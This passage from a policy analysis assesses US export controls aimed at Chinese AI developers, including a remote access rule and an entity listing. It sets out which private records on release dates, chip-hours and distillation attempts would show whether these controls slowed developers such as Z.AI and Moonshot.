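| Remote access rule | 19 November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data centres abroad | Less Chinese training on rented chips | Data centres seek other customers; effect on models unknown |
| Megaspeed listing | 24 November 2026 | Anyone sending American items to seven companies | Less diversion of chips | Malaysia told data centres not to serve them |

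The last four measures are less than two months old, so it is too early to judge whether they change the development of AI models. BIS never enforced its control on model weights, so the control's only possible effect was any caution it caused while companies expected to have to comply.

The older measures have longer records, but their results have been unimpressive. CAISI reports that Z.AI's revenue doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. The company's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in mid-July. Its placement on the US Entity List clearly did not cripple it. The chip controls probably had a larger effect, since Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to rent chips abroad.

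### What data would settle the question

Researchers would need three kinds of mostly private records. The simplest are planned release dates, recorded in advance. If, before August 2026, Chinese laboratories usually released models two months later than planned, a two-month delay to GLM-5.5 would need no special explanation.

Records of computing use would show whether Chinese developers had lost capacity or moved it. Data centre operators know how many chip-hours each customer buys, and BIS will learn some of this from licence applications. BIS could publish totals by country without naming anyone. If use fell in Malaysia and rose by the same amount in Europe, that would mean the rule had moved the training without reducing it.

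The most useful evidence on distillation would be a monthly count of the exchanges that each American developer attributes to each suspected company, made by the same method before and after every new safeguard. The developers would have to combine their counts, because if Moonshot has switched to Google's and Meta's models, Anthropic's records alone would wrongly suggest success.

Comparing Chinese companies could then help separate the causes. Moonshot depends on rented chips abroad, while Z.AI has some of its own at home. If the remote access rule matters most, Moonshot should slow down more than Z.AI after the February deadline. If the safeguards matter most, both should slow down, particularly in the reasoning and coding skills that distillers sought. The comparison would be rough, because it involves only two companies and Reuters's source expects the rule to delay Z.AI too. On Moonshot's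 usual schedule, Kimi K4 would appear around January and be trained mostly before the deadline, so the model after it would be a better test.
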